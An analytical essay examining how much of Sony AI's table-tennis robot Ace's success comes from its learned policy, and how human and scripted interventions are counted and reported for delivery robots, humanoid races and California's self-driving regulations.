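The serve paper's headline figure, direct points on up to 21% of attempts, comes from the best session, in March 2026. The figure was 1.6% in February, or two serves out of 125, and 10.5% over all six sessions.

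### What the returns show about the policy

The return rate is the closest published measure of how well the learned policy performs. To return a ball, Ace has to get the racket to the right place at the right angle and speed, and the policy chooses that movement. Sony AI reports that Ace returned more than 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns a second.

A return is only part of a point. A player who returns each ball 75% of the time will return five in a row only 24% of the time. The return rate also depends on the cameras, the arm, and the resting pose the policy started from.

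Dürr and colleagues built a replay benchmark to compare policies on the same shots. It uses sensor recordings of 139 serves and 484 other strokes that people played against Ace in April 2025. The benchmark feeds these recordings to a policy and simulates the arm's response. When the simulated racket reaches the ball, or the recording runs out, a physics model predicts where the ball goes.

The incoming balls and sensor errors are therefore real, which makes this a harder test than an ordinary simulation. But each shot is separate and nobody hits the ball back, so the benchmark measures how well a policy returns balls, not how well it builds up a winning position.

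The researchers trained three networks for each setting. When they halved or quartered the number of sensor readings per second, the return rate fell steadily. Letting the network act twice as often also made the results worse, possibly because the learning problem became harder. Networks trained without sensor noise did worse on average too.

The most revealing test removed the spin measurements. The return rate dropped considerably, but the networks still returned more than 65% of shots. They received only the ball's recent positions, and their training had encouraged them to infer the spin from its path. This is good evidence that the policy learned something substantial about how a ball flies, and that the spin cameras were responsible for some, but far from all, of Ace's performance.

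None of these experiments removed the reset planner, the collision check or the routine that chose the resting pose. They show how the policy depends on its sensor inputs and training, but not how much it depends on those three components.

*GASP* (2026) provides a little evidence on the planner. It tested a new reset planner on a table tennis robot, apparently Ace, that combined a learned policy with planned resets. With the new planner, about half as many movements during training involved collisions, while the return rate hardly changed (85.8%, compared with 87.3% for the old planner). The policy doesn't seem to need one particular planner, but both versions had one, so the test doesn't show how the policy would perform without a planner.

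### The missing override count

Dürr and colleagues report that the collision check takes about 1.5 milliseconds, but not how often it overrode the policy. Torrente and colleagues don't report an override rate either. The *GASP* result is only a relative change, so the share of movements with collisions could have fallen from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%.

The override rate would need to be labeled as per decision or per shot, because a low rate per decision can mean that many shots include an override. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, cite measurements showing that top players have an average of 0.66 seconds between the opponent's hit and their own. Ace's network could make about 20 decisions in that time. If the check overrode 1% of decisions independently, about 18% of shots would include at least one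 override. If it overrode 10%, about 88% would.

The check's overrides could have reduced or increased the number of successful returns, so their frequency affects how much credit the policy deserves. If the check almost never intervened before a hit, the returns would be almost entirely due to the policy. If it often did, it may have caused some misses by stopping good swings, and some successful returns may have come after it kept the arm from hitting the table.

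A perfect collision record couldn't replace the missing count, because even policies that chose actions at random never broke the safety limits in a test of a similar method, *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (2021).

The bounds from takeover counts aren't useful for whole matches, because every shot ends with a scripted reset. Switching off the resets would also be an unfair test, because the training never required the policy to bring the arm back by itself. A better measure is the share of balls returned with no override between the start of the approach and the hit.

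### Later matches against professionals

In December 2025, Ace beat two elite players and one professional, and lost to another professional. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists Ace's matches against professionals in the following months.

| Date in 2026 | Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Nagao | 195 | 100% | No |
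| 26 February | Shiomi | 32 | 75% | No |
| 4 March | Ono | 296 | 0% | No |
| 18 March | Shiomi | 32 | 100% | No |
| 18 March | Okano | 179 | 100% | No |
| 25 March | Kihara | 13 | 100% | Yes |
| 25 March | Ryuzaki | 99 | 33% | Yes |
| 25 March | Igarashi | 211 | 50% | Yes |
| 21 April | Hirano | 5 | 100% | Yes |

Ace won at least one match against seven of the eight players. Mukai and colleagues say eight of nine, probably because they count Shiomi's two sessions separately. Men and women are ranked separately, so the rankings don't put all eight players on one scale.

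This is a large improvement on April 2025, but we can't tell from the scores how much of it came from the better policy, because other parts of the system changed over the same period. The new policy network had about twice as many parameters as before, and one network could now play nine kinds of shot. Its training included shots from stronger players and a new reward for moving early to where it would hit the ball. The engineers also improved the physics models, fitted stronger motors to two joints, took more than 4 kg off the robot's base, sped up ball detection and replaced the method for finding serves.

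Ace's serves helped it in its most prominent match, against two-time Olympic silver medalist Miu Hirano, where it scored direct points on eight of its 40 serves. Hirano, like the other professionals on the list, had never played Ace. Some of Ace's advantage may have come from being unfamiliar, although it did better in its second session against Shiomi than in the first.

### The Rubik's Cube dispute

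OpenAI faced a similar argument about credit in October 2019, when it published *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning moved the fingers of a robot hand, but a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, decided which face to turn next. The hand solved the cube about 60% of the time from easier scrambles and 20% from the hardest.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and OpenAI disagreed mostly about the word "solving". Marcus objected that the title and publicity would make people think a neural network had learned to solve the puzzle. OpenAI had named the algorithm in its paper, and had explained that it was interested in how the robot handled the cube because that was the difficult part.

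Kociemba's algorithm reliably finds a solution, so when the hand failed, the cause was almost always in handling or sensing the cube. The 20% success rate was therefore a reasonable measure of how well the learned policy and its sensors worked, even though the policy could not solve the puzzle on its own.

Ace's match score is harder to interpret because the parts outside the policy can win points by themselves. The name of Ace's task is less misleading, though. Most people would accept that returning fast, spinning balls is a large part of playing table tennis, but few would say that turning a cube's faces on instruction is a large part of solving it.

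### How much credit the learned policy deserves

The case for the learned policy is strong in rallies, because nobody had written a script that could rally at Ace's level. Earlier table tennis robots mostly played cooperative rallies, and Sony AI says that none had got beyond amateur level in competition. In April 2025, Ace won about half of the points its opponents served, without hitting harder than they did. Its fastest return left the racket at 16.4 metres per second, compared with 25.9 for the human players.

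That doesn't rule out writing one for this robot. Ace takes about 20 milliseconds to respond to what its cameras record, while elite players take about 230. Stone told Sony AI's interviewer that no earlier project had such a good robot or such good tracking. John Billingsley, a pioneer of robot table tennis, made the same point less kindly in Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026), saying that the team had gone at the task "mob-handed" and used "sledgehammer techniques". With the same cameras and arm, a conventional controller might also do much better than earlier robots did.

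The team reports no comparison between Ace's network and a good hand-written rally controller on the same hardware. They used a different controller to collect the first 200,000 steps of training data, but they don't report how many balls it could return. Testing a good hand-written controller on the replay benchmark would be easy and safe, since the arm is simulated. If it returned far fewer of the 623 recorded shots than the network did, better cameras or motors could no longer explain the network's advantage.

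Until someone does this, it's reasonable to credit the learned policy with most of the skill in Ace's returns, because it chose the swings and the replay tests show that it can handle real shots. The match wins also depended on a library of serves chosen by experts, rules for selecting shots, a planner that got the arm ready for the next ball, and unusually fast hardware. It is accurate to say that a robot beat elite players in April 2025, but attributing the wins to the learned policy gives it credit for points it had no part in winning.

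## What regulators, organisers and the public are told about interventions

Sony AI has published far more about Ace than most companies publish about their robots, but it is still hard to tell how much the learned policy and the hand-written controllers each contributed to its wins. A city official deciding whether to allow delivery robots on the pavement usually has much less information, often just the share of deliveries that arrived.

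That share describes how the service did last month with last month's staff, but it doesn't show how close the operators are to their limit. Suppose one remote operator looks after 20 robots and each needs two minutes of help per hour, so the operator is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If snow triples the need for help, the operator has two hours of work to do each hour, and robots will wait at kerbs. If each robot normally needed only ten seconds of help per hour, the same snow would raise the operator's workload from about three minutes per hour to ten. Both fleets could have had identical delivery records before the snow.

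The official also can't tell whether a rising success rate comes from better software or from more operators. Contest organisers, robot companies and regulators publish some information about human help, but they count that help in very different ways.

### A time penalty for remote control

At Beijing's first humanoid half marathon, in 2025, operators had to guide the robots throughout the race, and only six teams finished, according to *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). More than 100 teams took part in April 2026, some with autonomous robots and some with remote-controlled ones. The organisers ranked them together by multiplying the remote-controlled times by 1.2, according to *扔掉遥控器，是具身智能的终极关卡* (巨潮WAVE, 2026), a Chinese business column.

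The first robot over the line was a remote-controlled Lightning, a model made by Honor, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, or 2,899 seconds. Its adjusted time was

$$2{,}899 \times 1.2 = 3{,}478.8 \text{ seconds} \approx 57 \text{ minutes } 59 \text{ seconds}$$

It therefore lost to another Lightning, which had navigated the course autonomously. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) also gives the winner's time as 50 minutes 26 seconds. The remote-controlled robot would have needed to finish in about 42 minutes to beat that time after the adjustment.

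Both robots were the same model, so their times give a rough idea of how much the operator's help mattered. The autonomous robot took 4.4% longer, though different teams had prepared the two robots, so steering may not explain the whole gap. The penalty was more than four times that gap. A penalty that large makes sense as a way to encourage autonomy, which 巨潮WAVE gives as its purpose, but 57:59 is not an estimate of how fast the robot would have run without its operator. A fixed multiplier is also the same for a robot that needed steering round one bend as for one that needed it for all 21 km.

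The labels "remote-controlled" and "autonomous" describe who chose the route. In the remote-controlled group, a person handled bends, potholes and obstacles, while the robot worked out its own steps and kept its balance. Such a robot may have an excellent learned walking policy. An autonomous robot may depend heavily on hand-written code, because the label rules out human takeovers during the race but allows scripted ones.

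巨潮WAVE reports that 23 of the 30 competitive events at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, required full autonomy. In 2025, most events had let teams choose between remote control, partial autonomy and full autonomy. The 100-metre and 400-metre obstacle races still allowed remote control in 2026, with the same 1.2 multiplier. The Games had 51 events in total, according to People's Daily Online's *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026), so the 23 made up less than half of the full programme.

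Even a fully autonomous robot had some help. An operator sent the command to start, which few people would count as an intervention. Teams also mapped the skating oval in three dimensions beforehand, so that a robot could find its position to within centimetres by matching its laser measurements to the map. A good run there doesn't show that the robot could run through a stadium that hasn't been mapped for it.

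The changes also complicate comparisons between years. *Autonomous athletes* (2026) reports that the winning time for 100 metres fell from 21.50 seconds in 2025 to 8.64 seconds in 2026. Robots clearly became much faster, but using such times to measure progress in autonomy requires knowing whether a person or the robot was steering in each race.

### 99.2% of the distance

In December 2026, Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery platform Baemin, published results showing that its robots in Seoul's Gangnam district had covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. The headline *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) gives the figure as a share of journeys, which is a much stronger claim. It would mean that a person stepped in on one delivery in 125, whereas with 99.2% of distance, a person could have stepped in on every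 delivery.

Suppose a robot makes a 2 km delivery with one road to cross. It drives along the pavement at 1.5 metres per second and waits a minute at the kerb for an operator, who then steers it across 16 metres of road at half a metre per second.

| Measure for this delivery | Share without human help |
|---|---|
| Distance | 99.2% |
| Time, counting the wait as help | 93.5% |
| Road crossings | 0% |
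| Deliveries | 0% |

A person handled the only dangerous part of the trip, yet the trip gets the same distance score as Woowa's fleet. If every delivery went like this, the takeover rate per run would be 100%, and the bounds on what the robot could do alone would be 0% and 100%.

This doesn't mean that Woowa's robots work this way. In the headline of *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026), remote staff steer the robot "through every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel", but the Seoul figures in the article neither show this nor rule it out. The robots now drive more than 7,000 km a month by themselves. If people still drive them for 0.8% of the distance, that is about 56 km a month, enough for 3,500 crossings of 16 metres.

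Woowa also reports that one operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start, which limits the operator to at most three minutes per hour for each robot. If an average crossing takes 30 seconds of attention, the operator could handle six crossings per robot per hour and nothing else. Operators would find it hard to keep steering robots through every crossing in a dense district, but they could still help at the most difficult ones.

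Woowa also says that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. It doesn't give the starting figure, so this could mean a drop from eight interventions per delivery to one, or from one in every two deliveries to one in 16. Operators also used to watch every robot continuously. Now the system gives them a task only when it flags a robot as needing help, so they can no longer step in on a hunch. Part of the drop may therefore come from this change rather than from better driving.

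Woowa is also switching its driving software from separate modules for perception, route planning and control to a single model trained on driving data, 류 (2026) reports in *배민 배달로봇 '딜리', AI로 골목길 배우고 가상도로서 실력 검증*. A new version of the robot, with a rear camera and additional sensors, had gone into service by August, according to 전 (2026) in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*. A two-year trend therefore covers different robots, supervised in different ways.

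Averaging over distance also gives most weight to the roads a robot uses most. About 82% of the video Woowa had collected came from the busiest 10% of roads, and the company has since begun to favour footage from rarely visited alleys. If distance was spread the same way and the busy roads needed no help, people would have driven 4.4% of the distance on the other 90% of roads, which is a more useful figure than the average for a customer who lives in one of those alleys.

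Serve Robotics, an American operator, provides an example of why the unit matters. Rojas reports that its new learned navigation policy, which replaced hand-coded rules, reduced interventions by a third overall and raised speeds by more than 50% in crowded places. Suppose that interventions per kilometre fell by a third in a place where the robots became exactly 50% faster. Then

$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{2} = 1,$$

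so a robot there would need help just as many times per hour as before. The merchant would see fewer interruptions per delivery, while the operator's workload per robot would stay the same.

### What California counts

California started requiring companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements in 2014. The last full set of reports covers more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The California DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also leave out much of what the public sees. Companies didn't have to report disengagements in cars operating under a deployment permit, which they need for a full commercial service. They didn't have to report tests of systems below Level 3 on the industry's automation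 scale either, which need a driver's constant supervision.

In April 2026 California's DMV adopted new autonomous vehicle rules, the most significant update since 2018 according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The rules replace disengagements with a narrower category, the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". An event belongs in this category if a "malfunction or degradation" leaves the car's software or hardware unable to do its part of the driving reliably. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to such a failure. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies had asked for the change, arguing that the old rule led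 to burdensome overreporting.

The DMV has a good case. Koopman's main objection to disengagement counts was that they put pressure on companies to intervene less, and a driver who takes over as a precaution no longer adds to a published total. But the new category leaves a gap that matters particularly for learned policies. Suppose test drivers take over 100 times in a month:

- In 10 cases, a sensor or computer had failed.
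- In 60, the driver was being cautious or polite.
- In 30, all the equipment was working, but the driver thought the car had misjudged the situation. The car would have crashed in five of these cases.

The company would have reported all 100 under the old rule. Now it clearly has to report the first 10. The last 30 are harder to classify, because a neural network that misjudges a cyclist's speed may be running exactly as its engineers built it. Whether that is a "malfunction or degradation" depends on how the company and the DMV read the definition. If they decide it isn't, the total will leave out the five most important takeovers of the month, which were included in the old total but not identified as important.

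Other parts of the new rules may catch some of these cases. Companies must report crashes, miles driven, hard braking and any driverless car that becomes immobilised. In the version the DMV described in February, hard braking meant losing at least 3 metres per second of speed while slowing at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher. A car can brake like this without anyone taking over, so the count may reveal mistakes that nobody corrected. The California DMV is phasing in some provisions, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

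California also has rules based on the combined system's results, whether the software or a remote assistant made the mistake. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports that companies face penalties if their robotaxis block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

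The DMV can act on such results without a count of interventions. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the cars had driven through construction zones. A low intervention rate would not rule out this problem, because a car that drives into a closed lane without requesting help adds nothing to the count.

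### Advice from outside the car

Where a person sits can affect whether any record shows that they took over. California's rules distinguish four roles and take the definitions of two from the industry's standard vocabulary.

| Role | Where the person is | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Test driver | Driver's seat | Watches the road and the system, ready to take over immediately |
| Fallback-ready user | Driver's seat | Takes over when the car asks or has obviously failed |
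| Remote driver | Usually outside the car | Steers, brakes or accelerates in real time |
| Remote assistant | Outside the car | Gives the car information or advice |

The last role is the hardest to count. A remote assistant doesn't steer, but their answer to a question like the earlier one about a stopped school bus determines what the car does next, so it is a human takeover even if it takes only a button press.

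California now sets training and qualification standards for remote assistants, but the DMV's summaries of the new reporting duties don't mention a count of the assistants' answers to cars. The DMV's account of an immobilisation seems to cover cases where a driverless car stops and someone has to get in and drive it away, but probably not cases where the car waits for a remote assistant's answer and then drives on. The public record could therefore show how often remote help failed to get a Waymo moving without showing how often it succeeded.

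Companies can reply that a raw count of questions would repeat the mistake of the disengagement reports. Most questions are probably routine, and the count would make a cautious car that sends too many look worse than a reckless one. In Waymo's own simulations, fewer than one in 1,000 of its test drivers' takeovers prevented a contact, which supports the claim that most questions are routine. A more useful count would include only answers that changed what the car was about to do, and would list those about traffic lights, school buses and emergency scenes separately.

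The supervised self-driving feature in Tesla customers' cars is below Level 3, so California's disengagement reports never covered it, although drivers may take over from it many times a day. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat to monitor the drive. This monitor was neither in the driver's seat nor outside the car, and so doesn't clearly match any of the roles in the table. Someone comparing Tesla's robotaxis with Waymo's would need to know how often these monitors intervened and whether each trip had one.

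### A minimum report

A short standard report could fix most of these problems. It should state who was in control, as the half marathon shows, and give a unit for each rate, as the Seoul figures show. California's experience suggests it should also separate precautionary takeovers from necessary ones.

The table shows a completed example of such a report for an invented hospital robot that carries medicines between wards. The robot made 2,000 deliveries in a month, averaging 400 metres each. A hand-written fallback reverses the robot away from obstacles, and a remote operator can drive it.

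| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Combined success | 1,960 of 2,000 deliveries (98.0%) |
| Deliveries with a takeover | 300 (15%): 180 with scripted takeovers only, 120 with a human takeover |
| Number of takeovers | 260 scripted (one per 3.1 km) and 150 human (one per 5.3 km) |
| Distance under human control | 1.8 km of 800 km (0.2%) |
| Success without a takeover | 1,680 of 1,700 (98.8%) |
| Success after a takeover | Scripted only: 165 of 180 (92%). Human: 115 of 120 (96%) |
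| Policy-alone test | 178 of 200 (89%), at night in empty corridors |
| Needless takeovers | 35 of 100, chosen at random and replayed in a simulator |
| Changes since the last report | Policy retrained. The fallback now takes over 40 cm from an obstacle instead of 50 cm |

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that its robot completes 98% of its deliveries, or that it covers 99.8% of its distance without human control. A hospital manager who knew only those figures wouldn't expect that an operator had taken over 150 times that month, in 6% of the deliveries.

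The manager can also check the entries against one another. From the takeover counts alone, the policy's own success rate must be between 84% and 99%. The separate test measured it at 89%, with a 95% interval of 84% to 93%. To reach 89%, the policy would have to complete about a third of the deliveries that had a takeover, which is close to the simulator's estimate of 35%. If the simulator's estimate had been 90%, the manager would have reason to suspect that the simulated corridors were too easy or that the night-time test was unusually hard.

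Twenty of the 40 failed deliveries had no takeover. The trigger may have missed the problem in those cases, so they are a good place to start an investigation.

The last row helps readers avoid misreading trends. Suppose takeovers fell from 22% of deliveries last month to 15% this month. The fallback now waits until the robot is 10 cm closer to an obstacle, so it would take over less often even if the policy hadn't improved. Engineers can use the robot's distance logs to count how many of this month's deliveries came within 50 cm, the old threshold. If 21% did, the retraining had little to do with the drop.

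### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Most of the table takes little work to produce, because the robot's computer already has to record which component is in control. The policy-alone test and the replayed takeovers take more work. Large companies may already have the tools for both. Woowa, for example, can recreate situations from real streets in a simulator, where it tests new code every night. A start-up with five robots may have no such tools. It could leave those two entries blank and publish the bounds, which are wide but require only the logs.

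Commercial secrecy is a more serious objection for some entries than for others. A rival could learn almost nothing about how a network works from a takeover rate, but could use it to help estimate a company's staffing costs. Woowa was evidently willing to disclose this kind of information, since it published the number of robots per operator. A list of the places where robots get stuck would be more sensitive, and could also help vandals. California has already compromised on disclosure. It asks companies to describe their safety case but not to submit all the evidence behind it, and it dropped a plan to make operators of heavy self-driving trucks list every route. A regulator could likewise receive the detailed records in confidence while the public sees only the totals.

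Any published number gives someone a reason to improve it by the wrong means. Suppose the hospital robot's manufacturer tells its staff to cut takeovers, and they stop taking over in 60 of the 300 deliveries where they previously did. The policy completes 20 of those alone and fails the other 40. The share of deliveries with a takeover falls from 15% to 12%, which looks better, but combined success drops from 98.0% to 96.2%, and success without a takeover drops from 98.8% to 96.6%. Someone who sees all three figures will notice that the robot is getting less help than it needs. If staff instead take over at the slightest doubt, the success rate of deliveries without a takeover rises, but so does the takeover rate.

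Relabelling is harder to spot. A company could call a takeover "advice", or record a delivery as unaided after an operator nudged the robot past a trolley. The published totals would still add up, so an outside inspector has to compare them with the raw command logs, but this needn't take long. If 5% of the deliveries marked as unaided had help, an inspector who checks 60 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that did.
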